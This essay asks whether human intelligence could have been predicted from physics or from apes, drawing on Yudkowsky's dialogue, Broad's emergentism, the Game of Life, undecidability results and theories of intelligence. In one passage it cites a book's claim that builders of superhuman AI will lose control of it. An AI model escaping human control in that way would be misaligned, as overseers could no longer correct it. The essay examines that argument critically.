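# Could anyone have predicted intelligence? Emergence from matter and the chimpanzee–human comparison

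## The argument that minds came as a surprise

Humans are made of the same kinds of atoms as rocks and rivers, and their cells run on the same chemistry as those of other animals. Yet as far as anyone knows, only humans do science. Chimpanzees, which with bonobos are their closest living relatives, use tools and communicate with one another, but have never smelted iron or written anything down. Some writers argue that if nobody looking at matter, or at apes, could have predicted human intelligence, then people today should distrust their own sense of what minds can and cannot do, including any artificial minds that engineers may build. Whether this follows depends partly on physics and biology, and partly on how much people can infer from a single case.

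Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a compact version of the argument in *Surprised by Brains*, a blog post he wrote in November 2008 during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how abruptly artificial intelligence (AI) might change the world. The post is a fictional dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole universe up to the early hominids (the human line after it split from the chimpanzees' line) and have never seen an intelligence, "somehow" not even their own. One observer, the believer, thinks brains with language will start a new era, in which complex machines come from many brains building on each other's work instead of from natural selection. The other, the sceptic, thinks this is ridiculous.

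They start a long way apart. The sceptic supposes that the believer must mean brains will work perhaps 50% faster than natural selection. The believer means a thousand times faster. Pressed to say whether a brain the size of a planet could produce a new complex design in one day, he allows it ten percent, and the sceptic chokes. His boldest forecast, which he announces with some pride in not minding how silly it sounds, is that a billion years from now brains will design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Engineers do that already. So the joke is on the believer too: someone trying hard to be bold enough still falls short by a huge factor. (Yudkowsky wrote both parts knowing how the story ends, of course, and could make the believer as timid as he liked.)

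### The sceptic's objections

The sceptic loses the argument in hindsight, but several of his objections were sensible on the evidence he had.

Animal brains had existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing any machines, which is evidence that they were unlikely to start. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a rough idea of how strong this evidence is. After n trials without the event, the rule puts the chance on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). If 500 million years of brains count as 500 trials of a million years each, the chance that brains start designing machines in the next million years is 1 in 502, and the chance over the next hundred million years is about one in six. The sceptic could fairly say that this was unlikely to happen soon, but could hardly say that it was unlikely ever to happen. The rule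 also treats all the trials as alike, while the believer's main point is that language had made the latest stretch different. The believer also replies that the first replicator, the molecule that began copying itself and so started evolution, had no precedent either. This shows only that unprecedented things sometimes happen, and gives no reason to think that hominids were next.

The early hominids did not look promising. An essay on Edge dates the first crude stone tools, rock cores given an edge with a few blows, to 2.4 million years ago. Their likely maker, *Homo habilis*, had a brain of about 700 cubic centimetres, against 400 for a chimpanzee and 1,300 for a modern human. Little changed for roughly the next million years. In a passage of *Sapiens* quoted by Farnam Street, the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly says that archaic humans did not stand out among the animals, and that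 neither they nor anyone else had any inkling that their descendants would walk on the moon. The sceptic who doubts that a handaxe compares with the majesty of a dividing cell is therefore right about what each process had produced so far. But the disagreement is about how fast each process produces results, and natural selection had been running for billions of years when the toolmakers had barely begun.

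The sceptic's appeal to diminishing returns is weaker. Even if brains beat natural selection at first, he says, at some point more brain must add little. The believer answers that hominid brains keep getting larger, which one wouldn't expect if extra brain had stopped helping. They did grow, by about a tablespoonful every 100,000 years from roughly two million to 250,000 years ago, according to an estimate by the biologist E. O. Wilson cited in Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy*. The sceptic attributes this to sexual selection, and he has a point. Growth in brains is evidence that bigger brains led to more offspring, for whatever reason, but it is little evidence of whether they would ever lead to machinery. But even if returns must diminish eventually, the ceiling could be almost anywhere, and the sceptic had no evidence that it lay just above the ability to make handaxes.

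The sceptic also objects that brains couldn't build anything because they have no access to ribosomes, the molecular assemblers with which cells make proteins. The believer replies, "They'll think of a way", and the sceptic accuses him of treating brains as magic fairy dust. That complaint is fair, since the believer's answer would support any claim. But the ribosome objection is the weakest of the sceptic's objections. It assumes that new things can come only from the one manufacturing process he knows well, when he could already see birds building nests and hominids chipping stone by hand.

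The believer does better when he asks where the speed would come from. Natural selection tests a mutation in living organisms, over and over. He answers that a brain can use abstraction to learn about designs it has never tried from a few that it has considered, and so skip most of the search. He explains this badly, and the sceptic asks whether the power comes from a potion or an amulet. But some evidence was available. The believer himself points out that a frog can spot a fly, aim and catch it within a second. No generation of animals has to die for each correction of the frog's aim. But nobody could have predicted from a frog how far this ability extends.

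The sceptic's last big objection is that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, so nearly all the evolution that shaped hominid brains also shaped chimpanzee brains. The sceptic therefore expects that if hominids can trade ideas, chimpanzees will do it 95% as well.

Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived some seven million years ago, not one from the other, and both lines have been evolving ever since. A living chimpanzee is therefore only a rough guide to what the shared ancestor was like, and any difference between the two species today is the sum of changes on both branches.

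The sceptic was wrong, but his default expectation was reasonable, because close relatives resemble each other in most ways. However, he has no evidence for going from 95% of the genome to 95% of the performance, which requires performance to rise in proportion to shared DNA. The believer suggests "discontinuous returns on brain complexity". Asked why returns should be discontinuous, he says "Good question" and offers several guesses: learning that compounds during childhood, slightly better abstraction that makes search much faster, a brain strong enough to control itself, a threshold in the nature of thinking where one missing component makes a very large difference, a series of genetic changes that chimpanzees never started, or perhaps all of these at once, multiplying each other's effects. An observer could have thought of any of these explanations beforehand, but couldn't have known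 which, if any, was right.

Hanson added that useful genes rarely cross between species, so once early humans had evolved a key improvement to the brain, chimpanzees could not acquire it from them. Among humans, however, innovations spread between groups through imitation and talk. Some of the gap between the species may therefore reflect isolation as much as the size of the original advantage.

### What the story can support

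In the comments under *Surprised by Brains*, a reader asked how the argument was not a surface analogy. Yudkowsky replied that it was, and that if it proved anything the debate would have just ended. He later added that AIs are not like humans, that they will not arrive the way human intelligence did, and that he was choosing his analogies using knowledge the analogies do not contain. Their main purpose was to counter "absurdity bias", the habit of rejecting an idea because it sounds outlandish, even when better evidence is available. In a follow-up essay the next day, he conceded that the human case is a sample of one and that natural selection optimises very differently from human thought.

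Another commenter, whose name is missing from the surviving copy, called the dialogue a brilliant parable in favor of possibility but said it had no bearing on probability. Something is possible if nothing rules it out, and a great many possible things will never happen. A third reader noticed that the believer's feeling that something big is imminent seems perceptive largely because we know that humans exist. If the same conversation took place at a random earlier date, for example among fish, his timing would seem much less impressive.

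The second commenter seems mostly right. No one can work out how likely a given future machine is from a story about hominids. But such a story can still change someone's estimate indirectly. If they assigned a tiny probability only because the idea sounded absurd, and absurdity turns out to be a poor reason, they have to revise the estimate to fit the remaining evidence. The dialogue doesn't give that revised estimate.

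### The argument in three claims

Without the characters, the argument comes to this:

1. No theory available beforehand would have let anyone predict human-level minds.
2. A small biological change went with a huge change in capability.
3. So, when neither theory nor intuition leads people to foresee a capability, that is only weak evidence against it.

How hard claim 1 is to establish depends on what "predict" means. A thing is predictable in principle if a reasoner with unlimited knowledge and computing power could derive it from the laws of nature and the starting conditions. It is predictable in practice if people could derive it with the theories, data and computers they actually have. Minds may well be predictable in principle, unless they are strongly emergent, meaning that even the unlimited reasoner could not derive them from their parts and the laws governing those parts. Claim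 1 requires only that minds were unpredictable in practice, but it also requires that theorists would have given intelligent hominids no chance at all. If a theorist had given them a one-in-five-hundred chance, their appearance would not refute the forecast and would be little evidence against theory as a guide. No actual theorist ruled them out. Harari's remark that nobody had an inkling is true partly because nobody was making forecasts, and Yudkowsky's observers are invented. Claim 1 therefore depends on how well we can reconstruct what a competent onlooker would have thought.

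Claim 2 contrasts a difference in capability (what a system can get done) with a difference in mechanism (how it is built). Yudkowsky returned to this comparison in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main contention is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. In the book's online supplement, on a page called *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees none. They use "intelligence" as a label for capabilities, whatever the internal processes behind them. On another page, *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*,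 they describe human and chimpanzee brains as pretty similar biologically and infer that humans crossed some threshold, as though a dam had broken. They suggest that anyone who doubts this would need evidence that *Homo erectus* was trying to build nuclear reactors two million years ago and was very bad at it.

The challenge doesn't establish a threshold in the brain, because people 100,000 years ago weren't building bad reactors either, although by Wilson's estimate the brain's steady growth had ended long before. Writing is only about five thousand years old. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, stresses that the leap did not come shortly after the human and chimpanzee lines split. For claim 2 to support the argument, the biological change has to account for a good part of the change in capability, but "went with" leaves open how much came later from accumulated knowledge, while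 the brain stayed roughly the same. It also leaves open whether the rise was sudden, a question that recurs in disputes about AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human capability to far beyond it.

Claim 3 has to turn a single case into a general rule. By Bayes' theorem, learning that nobody foresaw a capability multiplies the odds that it is real by how often real capabilities go unforeseen, divided by how often unreal ones do. Suppose, for illustration, that a capability starts with a 10% chance of being real and that people never foresee unreal ones. If people also miss 90% of real capabilities, learning that nobody foresaw this one lowers its chance only to about 9%. If they miss just 10%, its chance drops to about 1%. So claim 3 holds only where people's theories are bad at spotting real capabilities in advance, and the hominid case is one data point on whether they are.

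The claim also covers only cases where theory leaves the matter open. In an earlier post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that although people have often been wrong to call things absurd, it doesn't follow that anything can happen. Many twentieth-century developments would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century, but as far as anyone knows, none of them violated conservation of energy. Knowledge of underlying laws should override impressions based on surface features, whether those impressions make something seem absurd or plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* describes a man who wrongly relies on such an impression. He is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, so he declines to think about evolution any further.

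Yudkowsky went further in that post, writing that over the last few centuries, people who judged the future by absurdity did worse than if they had said "I don't know" and spread their belief evenly over the outcomes. A commenter doubted this because examples of absurd things that came true are a highly self-selected sample. He recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had turned out about as close as the language of the time allowed. His objection also applies to the hominids, who are in the story because they succeeded, since nobody writes dialogues about two observers debating something improbable that never happened.

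## Whether a mind could be deduced from the laws of physics

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that can carry out any calculation. He held that it could work out the entire future and past. If so, it could have deduced chimpanzees, iron smelting and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry from the state of the hot gas in the early universe.

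Quantum mechanics has since complicated this. On the usual reading it gives only probabilities for what will happen, so Laplace's calculator could derive how likely each history of the universe was, but not which one would occur. Whether apes would evolve on one particular planet may depend on chance events that no calculation could predict. Chance matters much less to the narrower question of whether the calculator could deduce that a human being is able to do science. For this, it would be given an atom-by-atom description of the person and the surroundings, but would not be told that the atoms make up a human.

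### Broad's archangel

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) asked whether the behavior of material things in general could be deduced from their parts. He noted that a man who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave if he is told how it is put together and knows how springs and rigid bodies move. Chemistry seemed different. Chemists could not predict the properties of silver chloride from anything they knew about silver alone, chlorine alone, or the other compounds of either, so they had to examine a sample.

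Broad argued that predicting a whole from its parts requires knowing both how the parts behave separately and the law by which their separate behaviours combine, and that neither can be deduced from the other. His simplest example is two taps running into a tank. Each tap alone fills the tank at a known rate, but together they may not fill it at the sum of those rates, because each may run slower if they draw on the same pipe. Physicists had found one law of combination that held in every case they tested in mechanics, which is why the clock is predictable, but they had found none for chemistry. Broad calls a property emergent if no law of combination learned from other wholes would let anyone deduce it, even in theory. The link between the parts and the property is then a brute fact that people can learn only by examining that kind of whole.

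Broad took care to separate this from mere difficulty. "Let us replace Sir Ernest Rutherford by a mathematical archangel", he wrote, meaning a being who can do any calculation and sees atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is mechanistic (the whole follows from the parts and general laws), the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that its molecule has three hydrogen atoms to one of nitrogen, and that the gas dissolves readily in water. If chemistry is emergent, he would have to look at samples like everyone else. Broad left open which was true, but he was sure that in either case the archangel could not deduce what ammonia smells like. The archangel could predict the changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves behind it, but he could not know that these changes came with that pungent smell, or with any smell at all, unless he had smelled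 ammonia or someone had told him.

Physicists began to answer the chemical half of the question within two years. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied quantum mechanics to the hydrogen molecule and explained why its two atoms bond. The general law that Broad had missed does exist, since the same equation covers the electrons and nuclei in both isolated atoms and compounds. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were now completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve.

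Chemists later solved some of the equations of quantum mechanics well enough to correct a conclusion drawn from an experiment. Methylene is a short-lived molecule of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, and the spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg had concluded from its spectrum that its atoms lie roughly in a straight line. In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer calculated that the molecule is bent, at an angle of about 135 degrees. New experiments agreed with them, and Herzberg revised his interpretation. If Broad's emergent theory of chemistry had been true, not even an archangel could have calculated the molecule's shape in this way. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), argues that the theory was coherent but the evidence went against it.

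In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim objected instead that Broad's question was incomplete. They thought that calling an event unpredictable without naming a theory was like calling a single straight line "parallel." On their definition, a property of a whole is emergent relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a list of the parts' attributes. If the list includes silver's tendency to form a compound with certain properties when it combines with chlorine, deducing those properties becomes trivial. Broad had noticed this too, but thought it made no practical difference. A property that is emergent relative to the chemistry of 1925 can therefore stop being emergent when chemists find a better theory.

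This fits what happened in chemistry. It also fits the two fictional observers of the early hominids, whose difficulty came from their theories. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point with a coin. If someone can't see how a coin landed, their ignorance is a fact about them and not about the coin. But the archangel's problem remains under Hempel and Oppenheim's treatment, because we can specify the theory. We can take the complete and true laws of physics, whatever they turn out to be, with only the attributes those laws mention, and ask whether the smell of ammonia or skill at science follows from them.

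### Capability and experience

The philosopher David Chalmers asks the question in that form in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006). He thinks conscious experience is the only clear case of strong emergence, where even the archangel's deduction would fail. His reasons resemble Broad's. He draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If this is a new fact, the physical facts did not entail it. Opponents answer that she has gained an ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, and philosophers still disagree.

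Weak emergence, which Mark Bedau defined in a 1997 paper of that name, is much less mysterious. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the process step by step. (Chalmers uses "weak" more loosely, for anything surprising given the rules.) Weak emergence is an obstacle for people but not for the archangel, who can simulate anything.

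Intelligence in the sense of capability looks like a case of weak emergence at most. A scientist at work moves her hands, makes the air vibrate and puts ink on paper, and sometimes a rocket lifts off as a result. The archangel can follow these motions just as he could follow the nerve signals from the nose. He can predict that a chemist will lean over a flask, jerk back and write "pungent smell" in her notebook, even if he never finds out what the smell is like. Recognizing that the motions amount to science takes more than tracking atoms, but he can do that too, for instance by checking whether the marks in an astronomer's notebook match where the planets later go. Someone can therefore accept all of Broad's and Chalmers's conclusions about experience and still hold that skill at science is predictable in principle.

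That would be wrong if experience were strongly emergent and also moved matter, because particles inside brains would then move differently from what the laws tested elsewhere imply. Broad took this kind of possibility seriously for living bodies. Physicists have no evidence of it, although nobody has tracked the particles in a living brain closely enough to rule out small departures from those laws. History gives some reason to doubt it. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* quotes the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin, who held that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry" then under way. His examples were the power to direct the body's motions and the growth of generations of plants from a single seed. Biologists have since explained a great deal of both.

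Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as the next item in this series. The induction is good for capability but weaker for experience, because Kelvin's puzzles were about how bodies move and grow, not what anything feels like. It also doesn't show that people can foresee what an arrangement of ordinary parts will do. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows the higher-level patterns behind most of what the brain does.

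### Knowing the laws without seeing what they allow

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything, including minds, obeys the same fundamental laws. But he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, the idea that someone who knows these laws can reconstruct the universe from them. Many of his colleagues thought the hypothesis followed from the existence of such laws.

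Anderson's first example is also ammonia. Chemists describe its molecule as a pyramid with the nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base, so one end carries a negative charge. This puzzled Anderson as a student, because his professor was teaching him that no unchanging quantum state can be lopsided in that way. The chemists and the professor were both right. The nitrogen atom tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, and the only truly unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its reverse. Heavier molecules flip more slowly: hydrogen phosphide flips at a tenth of the rate, and nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride flipping at all. In sugar, with about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect a flip. Every sugar molecule from a living thing spirals the same way and stays that way, although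 the underlying laws treat left and right alike.

Anderson challenged his readers to predict the flipping of ammonia from the laws of quantum mechanics without first thinking of a pyramid, a shape that none of the molecule's unchanging states has. Broad had assumed that his archangel would know what the structure of ammonia must be. Human chemists work it out with the help of a picture they already had from the laboratory. The methylene calculation had such help too, since such calculations treat the heavy nuclei as fixed and work out how the electrons arrange themselves around them.

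Superconductivity is the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold metals. By Anderson's count, physicists knew every fundamental law they needed to explain it for 30 years before they managed to, even though they could observe it all that time. Predicting it without having seen it would presumably have taken longer. He adds that for an intelligent being made of gas and living on Jupiter, the properties of an ordinary crystal might be the more baffling puzzle. That being is in much the same position as the sceptic who had never met an engineer.

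*More Is Different* says less about minds than its reputation might suggest. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022), a collection of eight scientists' accounts of emergent phenomena in their fields, summarises the original paper's lesson as that we cannot infer chemistry from our knowledge of physics. That may be true of chemistry's concepts as a whole, but it is wrong about some molecules, such as methylene. Anderson allowed that there might be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology and culture, beyond the general rule that taking a system apart is feasible but building it up from the laws is nearly impossible.

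*The Flow of Wet Water* (1964), a chapter of Richard Feynman's lectures on physics, shows the same difficulty in the equation for water flowing past a cylinder. In suitable units, the equation has only one adjustable quantity, the Reynolds number, which is the density times the speed times the cylinder's diameter, divided by the viscosity. Below a Reynolds number of 1, the water flows smoothly around the cylinder. Between about 10 and 30, a pair of whirlpools sits behind it. Above 40, the whirlpools break off from alternate sides and drift away in a regular double row. At several hundred, a thin layer of the flow turns chaotic, and at around 100,000 the drag on the cylinder suddenly drops. Physicists learned most of this by watching water, because they could solve the equation only for the slowest flows.

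When Feynman's contemporaries used equations to describe the sun as a ball of hydrogen gas, they found no sunspots, though he was confident that the equations contained them. He thought Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, might already be adequate to describe life. But nobody could see whether it contains "frogs, musical composers, or morality", or whether something beyond it is needed, so he concluded that people can hold strong opinions either way. He hoped that a later age would find a way to understand the qualitative content of equations.

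Computers have supplied part of such a method. When a liquid fills the space between two nested cylinders and the inner one turns fast enough, wavy bands travel around it at up to a third of its speed. In 1964 nobody knew why. Twenty years later Gregory King and colleagues computed the speed of such waves from the equations and found close agreement with their measurements, but they already knew which waves to look for. Feynman wanted a method that would find the interesting things in an equation before anyone had seen them. Mathematicians have proved that, for some very simple rules, no such method can work in every case.

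### A worked example: the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in his Scientific American column in October 1970. It has no players. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells change at once, from one generation to the next, by these rules:

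- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead in the next generation.

These rules are the complete physics of the Life universe, and a child can apply them. The R-pentomino is a pattern of five cells. Its first few generations look like this, with O for a live cell:

```
  0        1        2        3        4

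. . . .  . . . .  . . O .  . O O .  . O . O
. . O O  . O O O  . O O .  . O O O  O . . O
. O O .  . O . .  O . . O  O . . O  O . . O
. . O .  . O O .  . O O .  . O O .  . O O .
```

In the first step the central cell dies, because it has four live neighbours, and two empty cells to its left come alive, because each has three. Over the first four steps the number of live cells goes from 5 to 6, 7, 9 and then 8. Nothing in these steps suggests that the pattern is special. Every other pattern of five or fewer cells joined edge to edge settles down within ten generations, meaning that it dies, freezes or repeats, but the R-pentomino keeps changing. In generation 69 it produces a glider, a five-cell pattern that rebuilds itself one cell further along the diagonal every four generations. When Gardner's column appeared, Conway had followed the R-pentomino for 460 generations without reaching the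 end. A computer later showed that it settles at generation 1,103. It then has 116 live cells, which form six gliders that move away for ever and nineteen small objects that sit still or blink.

As far as anyone knows, the only way to find the number 1,103 is to run the pattern, so this is weak emergence in Bedau's sense. Bedau himself uses Life as an illustration. The archangel would get the answer at once, but even Conway, who chose the rules, could not see what they allowed. He conjectured that no finite pattern could grow forever and offered fifty dollars for a proof or a counterexample. Within weeks, Bill Gosper and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the money with the glider gun, which fires a new glider every 30 generations without end.

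Guns make it possible to build a computer inside Life. A stream of evenly spaced gliders can carry a message, with a glider for each 1 and a gap for each 0. If a gun fires an unbroken stream across the message at a right angle, timed so that gliders which meet destroy each other, the gun's gliders get through only where the message has a gap. The stream that comes out has the message's 1s and 0s swapped, which is what a NOT gate does. Similar crossings make AND gates and OR gates, which are enough for any logic circuit. For memory, gliders can push or pull a small square block, whose distance from a fixed point stores a number of any size. Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy gave a full design in *Winning Ways* (1982), and Paul Rendell later built a working Turing machine in Life. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's simple model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by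 following a fixed table of rules. With the right table and enough tape, it can run any program that an ordinary computer can.

This leads to a short proof that no general method can tell which Life patterns die out. Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the program it is checking would stop, and stops if it would not. Given its own text, the contrary program would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so the method cannot exist.

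*Winning Ways* extends this to Life by explaining how to build a computer there that erases itself from the grid if its program stops and otherwise never dies out. Anyone who could always tell which patterns die out could therefore always tell which programs stop. Mathematicians call such questions undecidable.

The result applies only when the grid is endless and the question has no time limit. If a pattern dies out, anyone can find that out by running it long enough. But if it is still alive after a trillion generations, no general test can determine whether it will ever die out. Many individual patterns are easy to predict, and anyone can answer any question about the first thousand generations of a finite pattern by running it. A board of ten cells by ten has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, so every pattern on it must eventually die or repeat an earlier state,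 and running it for that many generations settles which.

### Undecidable questions in physics

Physicists have found the same barrier in models much closer to real matter. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), Cristopher Moore showed that even a single particle moving in a suitably shaped three-dimensional landscape of forces can act as a Turing machine. The digits of the particle's position encode the machine's tape, with the symbols to the left of the reading head in one coordinate and those to the right in another. Stretching one coordinate and squeezing the other shifts all the digits by one place, which moves the head one square. Almost any question about where the particle ends up is therefore undecidable, even for someone who knows its starting position exactly.

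This unpredictability goes beyond ordinary chaos, where small errors in the starting position grow until the forecast is useless, but exact knowledge would fix the problem. However, it requires all of the infinitely many digits of the starting position to be physically meaningful. If each step doubles distances, an error of one part in a billion fills the whole space after thirty steps, so heat and noise in a real system would scramble the tape long before the machine had computed anything interesting.

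Mile Gu and colleagues (2009) took up Anderson's essay in a paper called *More Really Is Different*. They used the Ising model, a standard simplified magnet in which each site of a lattice points up or down and affects its neighbours. They chose the interactions so that, in the magnet's lowest-energy state, successive layers record successive generations of a grid world similar to Life. Large-scale properties such as the overall magnetisation then depend on what happens in that grid world in the long run. No general method can derive these properties from the microscopic description, though this result holds only for an infinite magnet.

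In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a similar result about a material's spectral gap, the energy needed to lift it out of its lowest state. Whether a material has a gap affects how it behaves at low temperatures. They constructed a family of quantum materials on a two-dimensional lattice, each of which has a gap or lacks one depending on whether a particular program ever stops. So no general method can decide from a description of such a material whether it has a gap. They also showed that for some individual materials, the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle the question. These lattices are also infinite. The gap can be computed for any finite piece, but the result may mislead, since a material can look gapless at every size tested and then have a gap at a larger one.

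None of these results shows that the archangel could not deduce a human mind. They concern endless time, infinite lattices or infinitely precise positions, and a brain has none of these. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information can fit into a region of given size and energy. For something the size and mass of a brain, the limit is roughly 10<sup>42</sup> bits. That number is finite, and questions about what a finite system will do in the next eighty years can in principle be answered by simulating it. Roger Penrose is the best-known dissenter. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he argued that mathematical insight depends on some physical process that no computer can imitate. But his proposal requires undiscovered physics, and few physicists or logicians have accepted his argument.

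An exact simulation is infeasible in practice. Fully describing the joint quantum state of just 300 two-state particles takes 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations are far more practical, but only when someone knows which details can safely be left out.

The undecidability results rule out a universal test that could determine, for any system of rules and any starting arrangement, with no limit on size or time, whether something like a mind will ever appear. (Some theoretical biologists go further and deny that evolution has any fixed space of possibilities to search.) Such a test would have helped an observer of the early hominids, but he did not need one that general. He had only one planet and a few species of ape to consider, and he lacked any theory linking brains to achievements. He would have been just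 as likely to fail if every question were decidable.

### Whether there are shortcuts

Even if a question is decidable, an answer may come too late to count as a forecast. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that this is normal in nature. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome substantially faster than letting it run. If brains, or the evolution that produced them, are irreducible, then anyone predicting them would have to run a computation as long and complicated as the real history.

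Two of his one-dimensional grid worlds show the difference. In Rule 90, a cell is on in the next generation if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Starting from a single on cell, the on cells after t steps match the odd numbers in the t-th row of Pascal's triangle, so a mathematician can find the state of a cell after a million steps from a few binary digits, without running the rule. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell is on in the next generation if exactly one of two conditions holds now: its left neighbour is on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is on. The middle column of the pattern looks random, and nobody has found a shortcut to its millionth entry.

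But nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing the n-th entry of that column takes at least about n steps. The best theoretical support for his idea comes from a related grid world, Rule 110. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most computer scientists believe that using many processors at once cannot dramatically speed up solving such problems. But this concerns the worst cases, and many particular cases may be easy. Gosper's Hashlife program, from 1984, stores how blocks of a Life grid develop and reuses the results whenever the same block recurs. It can skip billions of generations in regular patterns, though it gains much less in messy ones.

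The more damaging criticism is that people rarely need the exact state. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells of various grid worlds into blocks and kept only some of the information about each block. They found that some processes that seem irreducible in detail follow simple, predictable rules at the larger scale. Gas in a tyre is an everyday example, since a mechanic can predict its pressure even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

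Capability is a coarse property of this kind. A spectator who can't predict a single move of a strong chess player can still predict that she will beat a beginner. So even if the firing of neurons is irreducible, what a brain can achieve may still be predictable, as the pressure in the tyre is. The mechanic, however, relies on a theory that relates the coarse quantities of pressure, volume and temperature, and the spectator relies on having watched strong players win. An observer who has never seen an intelligent being has neither a theory of this sort nor past observations, and irreducibility doesn't explain why he lacks the theory.

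Wolfram also proposes that nearly all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, which would make a thunderstorm as computationally sophisticated as a brain. Even if he is right about what storms could compute under ideal conditions, that tells us little about minds. The Game of Life can run any program, but almost every random starting pattern ends as scattered blocks and blinkers, which do no arithmetic.

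### Theories that would predict intelligence

The missing kind of theory would take a description of a system and derive, at least roughly, what the system can accomplish. Several people have tried to write part of one.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is a definition of an ideal agent that comes from mathematics rather than physics. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives shorter hypotheses more weight, updates the weights on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. So someone who had never seen a mind could have written down a precise procedure for learning about almost any environment and acting well in it. That would have been some reason to take intelligence seriously as a possibility. However, AIXI is uncomputable, for the same reason that Turing's method cannot exist. Jan Leike and Hutter also showed in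 2015 that a bad choice of initial weights can make the agent behave arbitrarily badly for as long as one likes. Nor does the definition show whether a brain made of cells could come close to it.

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer tried to get intelligent behaviour from a rule that resembles a physical force. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), they simulated objects that always move to keep as many future paths open as possible. A cart under this rule balanced a pole upright, and a disk used a second disk to knock a third out of a narrow tube, as an animal might use a stick. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected that real inanimate objects do not behave like this. The simulated cart balances the pole because the program calculates the cart's possible futures at every step, and a physical cart would need something like a brain to do that. The simulations may show something about what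 intelligent systems have in common, but they don't explain how matter becomes intelligent.

The newest programme starts from working examples of intelligence, both brains and artificial neural networks. Surya Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, proposes a single science of both, built largely with the tools that physicists developed for matter with very many interacting parts. Ganguli, an applied physicist at Stanford, places himself in a tradition running from Anderson's essay to John Hopfield. In 1982 Hopfield treated a network of simplified neurons like a magnet and showed how it could recall a whole memory from a fragment. This was a modest mental ability that a physicist could derive from the parts.

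One of Ganguli's examples concerns why large artificial networks can learn at all. Training changes a network's connection strengths little by little to reduce its error, like a ball rolling downhill. Theory suggests that nearly all the places where the ball might get stuck lie close to the bottom, although intuition from hills in two dimensions would lead one to expect it to get stuck in some high valley. A valley is a place from which every direction leads up. If each direction were an independent coin toss, a point in a landscape of 100 dimensions would have about a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of being a valley, and these networks have billions of dimensions. Real landscapes aren't random in this way, but the physics of disordered materials also supports the conclusion that there is almost always some way down from the higher places.

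He also cites the scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to its size, the amount of data and the computing power used in training. They provide forecasts of a kind the hominids' observers lacked, but researchers found the laws by experiment. Ganguli writes that a theoretical explanation of how language models' performance depends on data has emerged only recently. The laws also describe average performance and don't identify which tasks a larger network will be able to do. This gap underlies the dispute over "emergent abilities" in language models.

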